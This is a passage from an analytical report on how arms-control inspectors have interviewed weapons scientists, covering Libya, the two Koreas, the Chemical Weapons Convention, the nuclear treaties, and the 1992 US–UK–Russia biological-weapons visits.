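Accounts differ on how long this openness lasted. World Nuclear News' *Non-proliferation dominates as IAEA looks to the future* reports that in 2008 ElBaradei praised Libya for "unrestricted and prompt access" to places, information and individuals beyond what its agreements required. Kelley writes that cooperation stopped quickly once sanctions were gone and oil sales had resumed. Kelley worked on the weapons inspections, but ElBaradei was summing up a much longer and broader inquiry. The agency also had a diplomatic reason to be generous about a case it was closing.

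Some questions remained open. Inspectors had found microfiches with designs for recovering plutonium from spent fuel, but according to the Los Angeles Times (2008), Libyan officials could name only a middleman who had sold the microfiches in the 1980s. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared artillery shells filled with mustard agent that he had hidden from the OPCW. Those shells were outside the IAEA's remit, but they show that a government can let its nuclear officials talk and still hide part of another programme it has promised to give up.

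#### Sanctions or Iraq?

American officials who had supported the invasion of Iraq presented Libya's disarmament as one of its results. Dick Cheney, the vice-president, pointed out that Gaddafi had come forward within days of the capture of Saddam Hussein. Kelley also gives the war much of the credit. In his view, Libya saw a country invaded over false claims about its weapons and feared it could be next.

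Martin Indyk, who had worked on the Middle East in the Clinton administration, argued in 2004 that the Iraq war had not forced Gaddafi to give up his unconventional weapons, because Libya had already offered to do so in secret talks in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade. On this view, Gaddafi mainly wanted to end the sanctions and isolation that followed the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The UN lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility and agreed to compensate the families, but American sanctions remained and gave Libya a reason to offer more.

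The 1999 offer is hard to reconcile with Libya's later purchases. The IAEA reported that two centrifuges of a newer design arrived in September 2000, and that the smuggling network that supplied them later arranged parts for 10,000 more. Libya may have wanted them as bargaining chips, but they were expensive ones. Sanctions, the interception and the war all put Libya under heavy pressure. The wish to escape sanctions explains why it wanted a deal, while the interception and the war better explain why it opened everything when it did.

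### South Korea, 2004

South Korea was a democracy allied with the United States, and it faced neither sanctions nor a threat of war. In August 2004 it told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had made about 200 milligrams, a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs, but some of it was enriched to 77 per cent, not far below weapons grade. The government said it had learned of this only that June.

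The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) confirms that inspectors interviewed "a number of the scientists involved". It credits South Korea's "active cooperation" for the interviews and for the photographs, samples and records inspectors obtained, and cites no clause that entitled them to interviews. South Korea's basic agreement with the agency obliged it to report nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. An additional protocol, in force since February 2004, required it to provide more information and access. Neither text lists interviews with scientists among the inspectors' rights, so although South Korea had to account for the experiments, it allowed the interviews by choice.

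South Korea had earlier refused the agency's requests to visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. After the protocol took effect, it allowed a visit but no samples, and still denied that the laser work had involved nuclear material. It admitted otherwise in the first declaration that the protocol required, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* notes. The agency also had physical evidence of an older experiment, having found traces of plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul in 1997. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work when the agency raised the matter in 1999, but after further samples it admitted in March 2004 that scientists had tried to separate plutonium in 1982.

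South Korea's government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. Few people except the scientists could support that claim, so the government had a strong interest in letting them speak. But they were state employees, which made them imperfect witnesses on this point. South Korea had also dismantled the laboratories that turned uranium into metal. The scientists' accounts could not replace the missing equipment, and the agency could not confirm how much metal the laboratories had made.

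### North Korea, 2008

On 12 July 2008 North Korea agreed in writing to interviews, in a communiqué issued with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States during talks on its nuclear programme. The communiqué set up a system to verify the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, with measures including "visits to facilities, review of documents, interviews with technical personnel" and anything else the six agreed on unanimously. Experts from the six countries would do the work, with the IAEA helping when needed. A working group would settle the details by consensus, so North Korea could block any plan for choosing interviewees or keeping officials out of the interviews.

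The working group never agreed on a plan. The United States wanted to take samples and visit sites that North Korea had not declared, and it delayed taking the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism until it had a detailed agreement. In August North Korea said Washington was mistaken if it thought it could search the country as it had searched Iraq, and stopped disabling its reactor at Yongbyon. The United States removed North Korea from the list in October, saying it had accepted sampling. A month later North Korea said it had agreed only to visits, documents and interviews. Talks in December failed to produce a written protocol, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009. American specialists working on the disablement at Yongbyon had talked to North Korean engineers, but nobody held an interview under the communiqué.

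North Korea accepted interviews but rejected sampling. It had learned from IAEA measurements in 1992 that samples could contradict its account of how much plutonium it had made. A government with so much control over its citizens can probably prepare an engineer for an interview, but it can't control what a sample of nuclear waste reveals.

### How intrusive was the access?

The table applies the six questions from the first section to each case. "Not stated" means the accounts cited above leave the point open.

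| | South Africa | Libya | South Korea | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the person? | IAEA could ask for people | IAEA asked, Libya provided senior staff | Not stated | Left to the working group |
| Who was present? | A cleared interviewer for design questions; minders not stated | Libyan hosts at some meetings | Not stated | Left to the working group |
| Where? | Inside South Africa | Mostly in Libya, some talks in Vienna | At sites in South Korea | Left to the working group |
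| Could the state refuse? | Yes, and it barred two subjects | Yes, beyond its existing duties | Yes, as to interviews | Yes, through the consensus rule |
| Did it owe a list of names? | None known | None known | None known | No |
| Did the other side owe the same? | No | No | No special exchange for these interviews | No, though the stated aim covered the whole peninsula |

These terms are far milder than those of resolution 1441. None of the four states is known to have promised a full personnel declaration, and none gave up its power to refuse an interview. Yet inspectors in South Africa seem to have got franker answers than UNMOVIC got in Iraq, although no order compelled South Africa to cooperate. But a state can withdraw access it has volunteered, as Libya did, by Kelley's account, once it had what it wanted.

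### Did coercion produce the access?

Libya best fits the claim that access follows coercion. It was under sanctions, its suppliers had been exposed, and a neighbouring region was at war over the kind of weapons Libya was trying to build.

Outside pressure explains South Africa's disarmament better than it explains the interviews. Sanctions and isolation helped persuade de Klerk to end the programme. But the United States had lifted most of its economic sanctions in July 1991, almost two years before the disclosure, although a UN arms embargo remained. Kelley attributes the invitation mostly to domestic politics. The government expected elections and the end of apartheid, and before it lost power it wanted an independent record of what it had done with the weapons.

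South Korea is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the claim. The IAEA's board could have referred the case to the Security Council, as many observers expected, but Arms Control Today reports that it expressed "serious concern" and made no referral. If the risk of a referral counts as coercion, then so does the enforcement of almost any treaty, and the claim means very little. South Korea had chosen to accept that risk when it signed. In 2002 inspectors could not get into the laser centre, despite South Korea's friendly relations with their governments. That changed because a new agreement required a declaration and samples had made continued denial difficult.

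North Korea, by contrast, had been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006. Pressure led its government to promise the interviews, but it had not decided to give up its weapons and did not carry out the interviews.

### What a state gains when its people talk

A state that has ended its weapons programme has to prove that the programme is gone. Destroying the records, as both South Africa and Iraq did, makes this harder. When ElBaradei praised Libya in February 2004, he said that a country with an undeclared programme behind it needed to show "maximum transparency" (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog report chief hails Libyan cooperation*, 2004). Former staff can help, because honest people can give matching accounts without rehearsing them, while a government that is still hiding something has to coach everyone who might be asked.

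An example with invented numbers shows how much this can reassure outsiders. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a state still has a hidden programme. Inspectors interview 20 specialists, each of whom has a one in ten chance of revealing the programme if it exists. If it does exist, the chance that all 20 keep it secret is only about 12 per cent (0.9 to the power of 20). An honest state always passes, assuming the inspectors make no false accusations. After 20 clean interviews, the chance of a hidden programme therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent.

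If a minder sits in on every interview and cuts the chance of a slip to one in fifty, the same 20 interviews bring the figure down only to 40 per cent. An honest government that insists on minders loses most of the benefit of letting its people talk. This calculation simplifies real interviews, in which colleagues can rehearse together and honest people misremember, but both problems make frank conversation more valuable to a state that wants to be believed.

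A refusal to open up is weaker evidence of hidden weapons than this reasoning suggests, as Iraq showed in 2003. A disarmed state may refuse out of fear, or to protect conventional military secrets or corrupt officials. South Africa handled this well by naming its forbidden subjects before the interviews began. When an engineer would not discuss missiles, inspectors knew why and had no reason to suspect a hidden bomb. The method works only if the forbidden subjects are narrow. Russia admitted in 1992 to a Soviet biological weapons programme but kept its military laboratories closed, which left the main question unanswered.

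The benefit also depends on how other governments respond. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, subject to inspection, and Kelley attributes this to the trust it had earned. Libya got its sanctions lifted, but in 2011 NATO aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew and killed Gaddafi. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless before an attack.

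## What treaties among equals allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest example of states accepting interviews on equal terms. The same inspection rules bind all 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Even its supervised interviews go further than anything in the main nuclear arms treaties.

### The Convention's interview clause

Paragraph 46 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's general inspection rules lets inspectors interview "any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts, so they may pick a shift worker instead of the plant manager. In practice they can choose only among people they meet on site or find in the records, because the Convention does not require a state to hand over a list of staff. The paragraph also does not mention former staff, so it gives inspectors no clear right to question an engineer who designed a reactor but has since retired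 or moved to a military institute.

Paragraph 46 gives inspectors the right to conduct interviews with an official of the inspected state present, so they can't claim that the Convention entitles them to a private conversation. For the rest of the inspection, the state can choose whether to send escorts. The state also arranges any interpreters the inspectors need, at the OPCW's expense, so an engineer may have to speak through an interpreter arranged by her own government while an official listens. On request, the state receives copies of the information inspectors gather about the plant.

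Inspectors may request only the information they need for the inspection, and the state must supply it. The duty to answer falls on the government, as it did at Versailles and in the first resolutions on Iraq, and not on the engineer. The only ground the paragraph gives an official for objecting to a question is irrelevance, so a trade secret is not in itself a reason to object, although the official can easily describe one as irrelevant. If the head of the team insists, the inspectors put the question in writing and the state replies.

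This procedure stops the official from blocking a question outright. But the reply comes in writing from a ministry that has had time to prepare it, and the paragraph sets no deadline. So the inspectors lose what makes an interview useful, such as a hesitation or a detail that contradicts what a colleague said an hour earlier.

The state can also refuse to allow an interview. Inspectors may then record the refusal, and any explanation, in the part of their report on the state's cooperation. They have ten days to finish the report, which remains confidential, and the state may attach comments. If the state's cooperation fell short, the head of the OPCW asks it for clarification. If doubts remain, or the facts suggest a breach, the matter goes to the Executive Council, the body of 41 member states that oversees the organisation. A refusal can become a serious diplomatic problem, but probably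 only long after the inspectors have left.

At ordinary chemical plants, inspectors have a stronger right to interview people than to read documents. The special rules for these plants in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* let inspectors see records only where both sides agree that it would help. The rules set no such condition for interviews, so the general right to interview in paragraph 46 applies unchanged.

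These plants are not under suspicion, and the OPCW picks them largely at random. The state gets five days' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The Convention also caps the total number of inspections a state can receive each year at these plants and at those making the least restricted of the listed chemicals. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites the state has declared, up to a limit of 20. A state with 200 sites could receive at most 13 inspections, and a state with 1,000 at most 20. States agreed as equals to let inspectors question almost anyone on the site, but only for a day and only at a few sites each year.

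### Witnesses to an alleged attack

Part XI of the inspection annex gives inspectors a separate right to interview people when a state alleges the use of chemical weapons. They may interview and medically examine people the attack may have affected. They may also interview eyewitnesses, medical staff and anyone else who treated the victims or came into contact with them.

Inspectors can hold these interviews outside declared plants, in hospitals, refugee camps and other places they consider relevant, after consulting the state. They can also extend the investigation into a neighbouring member state if the OPCW arranges it with that government. A refugee who has crossed the border can then speak without an official from her home country present, although the host country might send one of its own.

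Part XI does not repeat the rule that an official must attend interviews, or the procedure for objecting to questions. But the general rules apply wherever Part XI does not provide otherwise, and they let the inspected state's representatives observe all verification activities. A government accused of an attack could therefore claim the right to observe interviews on its own territory.

The right is also poorly suited to finding out who made a weapon. It covers a nurse who treated the victims, but not a chemist who made the agent in a laboratory 300 kilometres away, unless he witnessed the attack.

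### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover sites that a state has declared. A member that suspects another of a breach can also request a challenge inspection at any site in that state's territory, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. The United States had once proposed even broader "anywhere, any time" inspections but later backed away from them.

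Suppose a member suspects a military laboratory. At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the laboratory's government learns which site they will visit. If it objects to the accuser's boundary around the site, it can propose a wider one. It then has up to 36 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to bring them to that wider boundary, and the two sides can spend another 72 hours negotiating where the final boundary should run. The government must let the inspectors in within 108 hours (four and a half days) of their arrival. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours.

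During the wait, inspectors watch the exits. They may photograph the traffic and check vehicles that leave, with limits to protect secrets, but they may not inspect people who leave or their private cars. It would be hard to truck out a reactor unnoticed, but a chemist could drive home on the first evening and stay there until the inspectors had gone. Inspectors could argue that he is still one of the "facility personnel" covered by paragraph 46 and that the state should bring him back, but the rules for challenge inspections don't expressly require the state to do so.

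Once inspectors are inside, the host may shield unrelated secrets under managed access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in another way. It may cover equipment and limit the chemical analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical is present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases it may let only one inspector into a room. The host may take measures to protect national security, but not to hide a breach.

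The right to interview staff applies here too, but a determined government could weaken it further. The team must begin with the least intrusive methods it considers acceptable and negotiate its particular activities with the host. A government could argue that interviews come last, or that their number and subjects are negotiable. It also briefs inspectors beforehand on which staff are available, which gives it some influence over whom they can question.

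No one has tested these provisions. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use between 1997, when the Convention took effect, and July 2025. No request has become public since. Members have instead asked the OPCW for improvised missions in countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Germany, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

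The OPCW still keeps its inspectors ready, and in September 2024 some of them practised interviewing through role-play in Geneva. Many governments are less prepared. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget and planned to pause operational activities in December 2026.

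The lack of requests does not mean that members trust each other. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accuses Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and wants the OPCW to identify those responsible. Rivals were willing to sign up to challenge inspections, but that is poor evidence of what they would tolerate if a team arrived at a military laboratory and asked to interview its chief chemist.

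Much escaped inspectors in Syria even though the state was bound by the Convention and by a Security Council order to give access to individuals. According to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW had raised 26 issues about the Syrian programme over 11 years, and 19 were still unresolved in 2025. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the interim authorities, bound by the same Convention text, gave the organisation "unfettered access" to sites and people. Its teams planned to interview those who knew the old programme. Inspectors and the new authorities have since found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, The Times of Israel reports.

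### What the nuclear treaties allow

Inspectors under the nuclear treaties can ask questions, but the state answers them. None of the texts in this table gives inspectors a right to interview an engineer of their choice.

| Text | Whom inspectors may ask | What they may ask about |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The host's escort | Ambiguities that arise during an inspection |
| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | The host's escort | Ambiguities that arise during an inspection |
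| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | The inspected state | Ambiguities that arise during an inspection |
| IAEA standard safeguards agreement, 1972 | The state | Its reports on nuclear material |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, 1997 | The state | Its wider declarations, and any inconsistencies in them |

In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required inspectors to ask their escort for any clarification. The escort had to include representatives of the facility, so an inspector might well have heard from someone who knew the missiles, but the host chose that person. If a question about a building or object remained unresolved, the host photographed the building or object and the question went into the inspection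 report.

The Chemical Weapons Convention repeats the passage on clarifications almost word for word, so its drafters had evidently worked from the missile treaties. They kept the right to question the escort and added a right to interview staff, so they deliberately went beyond what the superpowers had accepted for missiles. One likely reason is that an inspector can measure a missile, whereas the same chemical plant can make a pesticide or a weapon depending on how its staff run it.

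For 13 years, up to 30 INF inspectors at a time lived beside a missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. With the escort's permission, they could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site, only for leisure, and the host could send the escort with them. They must have met many local people, but the treaty gave them no right to ask those people about their work.

START I and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, kept inspectors under escort. The New START inspection annex, in the copy held by the American non-profit NTI, leaves inspectors' movements to the escort's discretion. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile but had no right to interview the officer in charge of it.

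These treaties required long lists of names, but they were the names of inspectors. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, which sets out the START I rules, allowed each side to list up to 400 inspectors and up to 300 monitors for permanent posts at missile plants. The lists gave each person's full name, date and place of birth and, if available, passport number. The receiving side could reject an inspector only if that person faced criminal charges there, had a criminal conviction or had been expelled.

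Washington and Moscow gave each other the personal details of hundreds of people, many of them specialists, while their missiles were still aimed at each other. This weakens the idea that rivals will never exchange names. But the inspectors were listed because they were going to travel to the other country, where they had diplomatic protection. Neither side had to name its missile designers, who would have gained nothing from being listed.

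The test-ban treaty allows inspections of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres where someone may have exploded a nuclear device. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists the permitted techniques, which include photography, radiation measurements, listening for aftershocks and drilling, but not interviews. Its rules about people, too, mainly concern inspectors. For example, members have 48 hours to issue visas to inspectors they have accepted. No inspection has taken place, because nine states that must ratify the treaty for it to enter into force, including the United States and China, have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification.

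### A right to see people in the IAEA's founding statute

The IAEA's standard agreement lets inspectors examine records, measure nuclear material, check instruments, and install cameras and seals. The Additional Protocol gives them access to more buildings and lets them take environmental samples more widely. Both texts also allow "other objective" methods that have proved technically feasible. Interviews would be hard to fit into that category, and the Additional Protocol requires the agency's board to approve any such method.

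Inspectors routinely talk to plant operators when they check inventories. They can also ask a state for access to particular scientists, as they did in South Korea. But they have no right to interviews, so a refusal is not automatically a breach. The agency can still press for answers, because the standard agreement lets it seek a special inspection if a state's explanations are inadequate.

The agency's own statute, which governments agreed in 1956, goes further. Article XII gives inspectors access to "any person who by reason of his occupation deals with" safeguarded materials, equipment or facilities. The state may send representatives with the inspectors, as long as they cause no delay. In one respect this is broader than paragraph 46 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it covers people by occupation, whether or not they are at the plant.

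The statute's drafters had in mind a state that received nuclear material or help and accepted inspection in return. When governments wrote the standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty some 15 years later, they defined inspectors' access in detail and left out the statute's reference to persons. Even that agreement is only partly a bargain between equals. It binds the states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites, under separate voluntary agreements.

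The Euratom Treaty, which six western European countries signed in 1957, is a closer example of a right among equals. It gives European inspectors access to all persons who deal with safeguarded nuclear material through their work. Governments may again send someone to accompany the inspectors. If a state or company opposes an inspection, the European Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice to order it, which is the closest any of these agreements comes to compulsory access. But the members were building a common market with common courts, and the treaty exempts material meant for defence. The treaty shows that equals can accept a strong right of access when they trust each other and the right does not cover their weapons.

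### Headcounts and disciplines for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and they expanded the reporting forms in 1991. These confidence-building measures are a political commitment rather than a treaty duty. Nobody checks the answers, and in many years fewer than half the members have submitted any.

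The forms nevertheless contain the closest thing to a personnel declaration among equals. For each main biological defence facility, a state gives the total number of staff, split into military and civilian. It also gives the numbers of scientists, engineers, technicians and administrative staff, lists the scientific disciplines represented and estimates the number of contractors. A jump from 40 scientists to 120, or the arrival of aerosol specialists at a vaccine laboratory, would give other governments a reason to ask questions.

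A state does not have to name a facility's staff, but some names appear anyway because it also lists the papers the facility has published in the past year, with their authors. Another government could use those lists to infer who works there and on what. But the lists leave out anyone who does not publish, and people in a secret weapons programme would be the least likely to publish.

Governments considered interviews when they tried to add inspections to the treaty. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts studied 21 possible measures, including interviewing. Negotiators then spent six years on a verification protocol. The chairman's draft of March 2001 included interviews among the methods for investigating a suspected breach. These would broadly follow the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with officials of the inspected state present. Most of the governments involved were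 prepared to keep negotiating on that basis.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials said the inspections would expose defence and trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. They objected to the protocol as a whole, so its failure doesn't show that supervised interviews by themselves were unacceptable.

### How far equals have gone

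Equals have agreed to some kinds of interview. They have accepted supervised questioning at declared or inspected sites, and interviews with witnesses to an alleged chemical attack wherever inspectors find them.

None of these agreements gives inspectors a right to meet a weapons specialist without an official present or to take one abroad to talk. The IAEA statute and the Euratom Treaty give inspectors access to people based on their occupation rather than their location, but both allow officials to accompany the inspectors, and both concern nuclear material under safeguards rather than weapons laboratories. No clause requires an individual scientist to answer questions, and even the Euratom court order is directed at carrying out the inspection. The agreements also don't require a state to list its specialists by name.

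Of the six questions used to measure intrusiveness, equals have conceded the most on who chooses the interviewee. Under paragraph 46, an inspector who notices a nervous technician at a chemical plant can ask to speak to him, even if the government has not prepared him.

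## Attempts at mutual questioning between rivals

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, several American writers proposed letting inspectors question the scientists and officials of both superpowers about hidden weapons, but none of their plans became a treaty. In September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia promised each other interviews at laboratories that might be working on biological weapons. Teams from both sides made visits for about a year and a half before the arrangement broke down.

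### Cold War plans to question people

In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958), an industrial engineer at Columbia University, looked for ways to catch a government secretly building 200 to 400 large missiles, which he estimated would be enough to devastate any large country. He found gaps in the physical methods of inspection. A government could build guidance electronics from parts sold in radio shops. His colleagues tried to estimate an American factory's past output from its consumption records, but the estimates were probably too inaccurate to expose a hidden stockpile. He also studied British-ruled Palestine, where a Jewish underground army ran secret arms workshops. British searchers could go from house to house under curfew, but they found no more than 1 per cent of the illegal weapons because the population shielded the people who made them.

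Melman therefore wanted inspectors to make use of the workforce. By his figures, the missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work, or 20,000 to 40,000 people for two years. Inspectors would sample registers of technical staff and lists of graduates, then find out what people in key occupations were doing. This would have given them something like a personnel declaration without relying on the state to write it. Inspectors would have "unrestricted access to places and to people", on the same terms in every country. Citizens would have a duty to report violations, and the inspectorate would protect those who did, if necessary by helping them move abroad. Inspectors would also steadily mail themselves test letters to check that nobody was intercepting reports.

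Even a very loyal workforce of this size might not keep the secret. If each of 20,000 people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling the inspectors, the programme would have only about a 14 per cent chance of staying hidden. But this assumes that people decide independently, and in Palestine the underground's leaders knew of no proven informer in their ranks. Many workers may also not know what they are making. Melman pointed out that much of the workforce on the wartime atomic bomb project did not know what it was for.

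In March 1958 pollsters asked people in six countries whether they would personally report secret weapons work in their own country to a world inspectorate. The share who said yes ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan, with 80 per cent in the United States. Saying yes to a pollster is easy, and Melman did not expect everyone who did so to report such work. He had no poll from the Soviet Union, where he thought inspectors might get almost no help from the public because the government could compel silence. Relying on the public to report would therefore have worked best in the countries where a secret programme was already hardest to hide.

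Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, went further in *World Peace Through World Law*, also published in 1958. They wanted to rewrite the UN Charter so that a world authority could disarm every state in stages over about a decade and try individuals who broke the rules. Anyone who knew of a violation, including individual scientists and not just their governments, would have to report it to a UN inspection service. Governments could not punish informants, who might receive rewards and asylum.

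The obvious objection was that both superpowers would have to submit to an authority with its own courts and police force. Neither showed any interest in giving up that much sovereignty, and without such an authority nobody could have enforced the duty to report or protected an informant from his own government. Sohn returned to the problem of enforcement in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*.

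Lewis Bohn, an American analyst, proposed a more limited idea called non-physical inspection, which did not need a world government. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes it as looking for violations "in people, not in places". Inspectors would supplement physical inspection by questioning people at various levels who were likely to know about a breach. They might also use lie detectors, which would record an official's pulse, breathing and sweating while he answered a narrow question, such as whether he knew of any hidden missiles. A yes-or-no answer would reveal far fewer secrets than a tour of a missile plant.

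Critics doubted that lie detectors worked. In the early 1960s American defence researchers still wanted basic studies of whether lie detection was valid, whether people could learn to beat it, and whether culture and politics affected the results. In 1965 a congressional committee concluded that there was no such thing as a lie detector.

Even a fairly accurate lie detector would have caused problems. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 officials and the machine wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. If the country had nothing to hide, 50 officials would appear to be lying. If ten of them knew of hidden missiles and the machine caught eight of those ten, the total would be about 58. The inspectors could hardly accuse a nuclear power of cheating over so small a difference. A government could also make sure the officials most likely to be tested knew nothing about any hidden missiles.

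#### Why none of the plans reached a treaty

The superpowers never negotiated the details of such plans. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, explains that the Soviet Union would not accept controls that went beyond the disarmament agreed, and the West would not disarm further than the controls covered. Since the two sides could not agree which weapons to give up, they were under little pressure to decide how to inspect them.

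Equal rights to interview each other's specialists would also have harmed the Soviet Union more than the United States. Soviet military strength and the Soviet system of government both depended more on secrecy than their Western counterparts did, and candid interviews would have threatened both. The United States also worried about its industrial secrets. Finkelstein thought that two rivals might find it easier to inspect each other than to agree on an international inspectorate, but mutual inspection would not have removed the imbalance.

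The superpowers reached agreements that did not require anyone to answer an inspector's questions. The test ban of 1963 covered only explosions that each side expected to detect from outside the other's territory, and the missile agreements of 1972 relied mainly on satellites. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor from a distance, because a laboratory that makes them can look like one that makes vaccines.

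### From a defector to the first exchange of visits

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed more than 60 people. Pearson recounts in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* (2004) that the United States raised the outbreak at a 1980 conference on the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet delegation blamed infected meat.

In late 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a large weapons programme hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit. The invitation was unconditional, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected return visits. The fullest insider's account of what followed the defection is David Kelly's *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Kelly, a British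 microbiologist not to be confused with the nuclear inspector Robert Kelley, took part in all the visits.

An American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations beforehand had given the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At the Leningrad institute, the hosts said that special milling machines were for grinding salt. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were researching smallpox, which senior officials had evidently not meant to disclose. The officials then contradicted the staff, and the visitors could not get a proper explanation.

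In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites. Three were military sites that had worked on biological weapons before the United States ended its programme in 1969. The team saw derelict filling lines and old storage bunkers, and claimed that the United States was preserving its capability for future use. One member was Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, who soon moved to the United States and changed his name to Ken Alibek. He wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the trip had convinced him the American programme was over. He also confirmed to Western officials that the Soviet side had deceived visitors to its own sites.

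### What the three governments promised in 1992

President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. In April he decreed that programmes violating it were illegal. The Americans and British still doubted that the work had stopped, and senior officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September. The US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) gives the text they agreed.

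Russia accepted visits to "any non-military biological site at any time", subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The visits would include "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping". "Comparable visits" to American and British sites would follow the first visits to Russia, on the same terms. For military sites, the governments promised only to set up a working group to consider reciprocal visits with the same four measures.

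On paper, the statement went further than the interview clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators in Geneva had just finished, because it neither required an official to attend the interviews nor limited them to facts relevant to an inspection. But it did not specify who would choose the interviewees, whether they could refuse, or whether the host could send a minder, and it did not require a list of names. It was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it set no penalty for a government that did not comply.

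In May 1993 the three governments filled some of the gaps with rules that required the host to brief the visitors and make sure that staff were present and had permission to discuss past work. The permission was a practical improvement, since a scientist bound to secrecy could not safely answer questions without it. In David Kelly's account, the rules did not say who would pick the staff. They also limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access, which ended "unrestricted access" after eight months.

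### The visits

The first questioning took place in November 1992, before those rules existed. Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute in St Petersburg, and Russia invited American and British experts to observe. The observers ended up asking the questions, while the senior Russian academics who were supposed to conduct the inquiry looked on. Officials from Biopreparat and the health and defence ministries also attended but played a passive role. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. The observers thought the inquiry was superficial and disliked much of what they had seen.

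The names of the sites and the dates of the inquiry come from David Kelly. The other dates below come from Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. Kelly puts Vigo first and Groton a week later, which fits the official dates.

| Dates | Site | Visiting side |
|---|---|---|
| 18–21 November 1992 | Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, St Petersburg | United States and Britain, as observers |
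| 5–16 October 1993 | Veterinary virology institute, Pokrov; chemical plant, Berdsk | United States and Britain |
| 10–21 January 1994 | Chemical plant, Omutninsk; microbiology institute, Obolensk | United States and Britain |
| 15–18 February 1994 | Pfizer site, Vigo, Indiana | Russia |
| 22–24 February 1994 | Pfizer site, Groton, Connecticut | Russia |
| 28 February–2 March 1994 | Plum Island Animal Disease Center, New York | Russia |
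| 22–25 March 1994 | Evans Medical, Liverpool | Russia |

British ministers gave Parliament two different counts of the Russian sites visited. In 1994, a minister mentioned five sites, with visits in November 1992, September 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, 1994). The 1999 answer gives four sites, with visits starting in October 1993. The fifth site is almost certainly the St Petersburg institute, which ministers seem to have left out in 1999 because the experts were there to observe an inquiry. September 1993 is probably a mistake, since David Kelly also dates the visits to October, but ministers did not explain the difference in either answer.

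#### What happened at the Russian sites

The visiting side gave about 24 hours' notice and a statement of its concerns, which it repeated on arrival. Staff had to explain the site's current work, its products and its research, and be ready to discuss the past. The public record does not contain the individual questions and answers, because the teams' reports were still classified in 2002.

At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams saw signs of weapons work done since the convention took effect in 1975, including large production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. They relied heavily on information from the defectors Pasechnik and Alibek to judge what their hosts told them. Questioning was therefore most useful where a defector had already supplied information to check the answers against.

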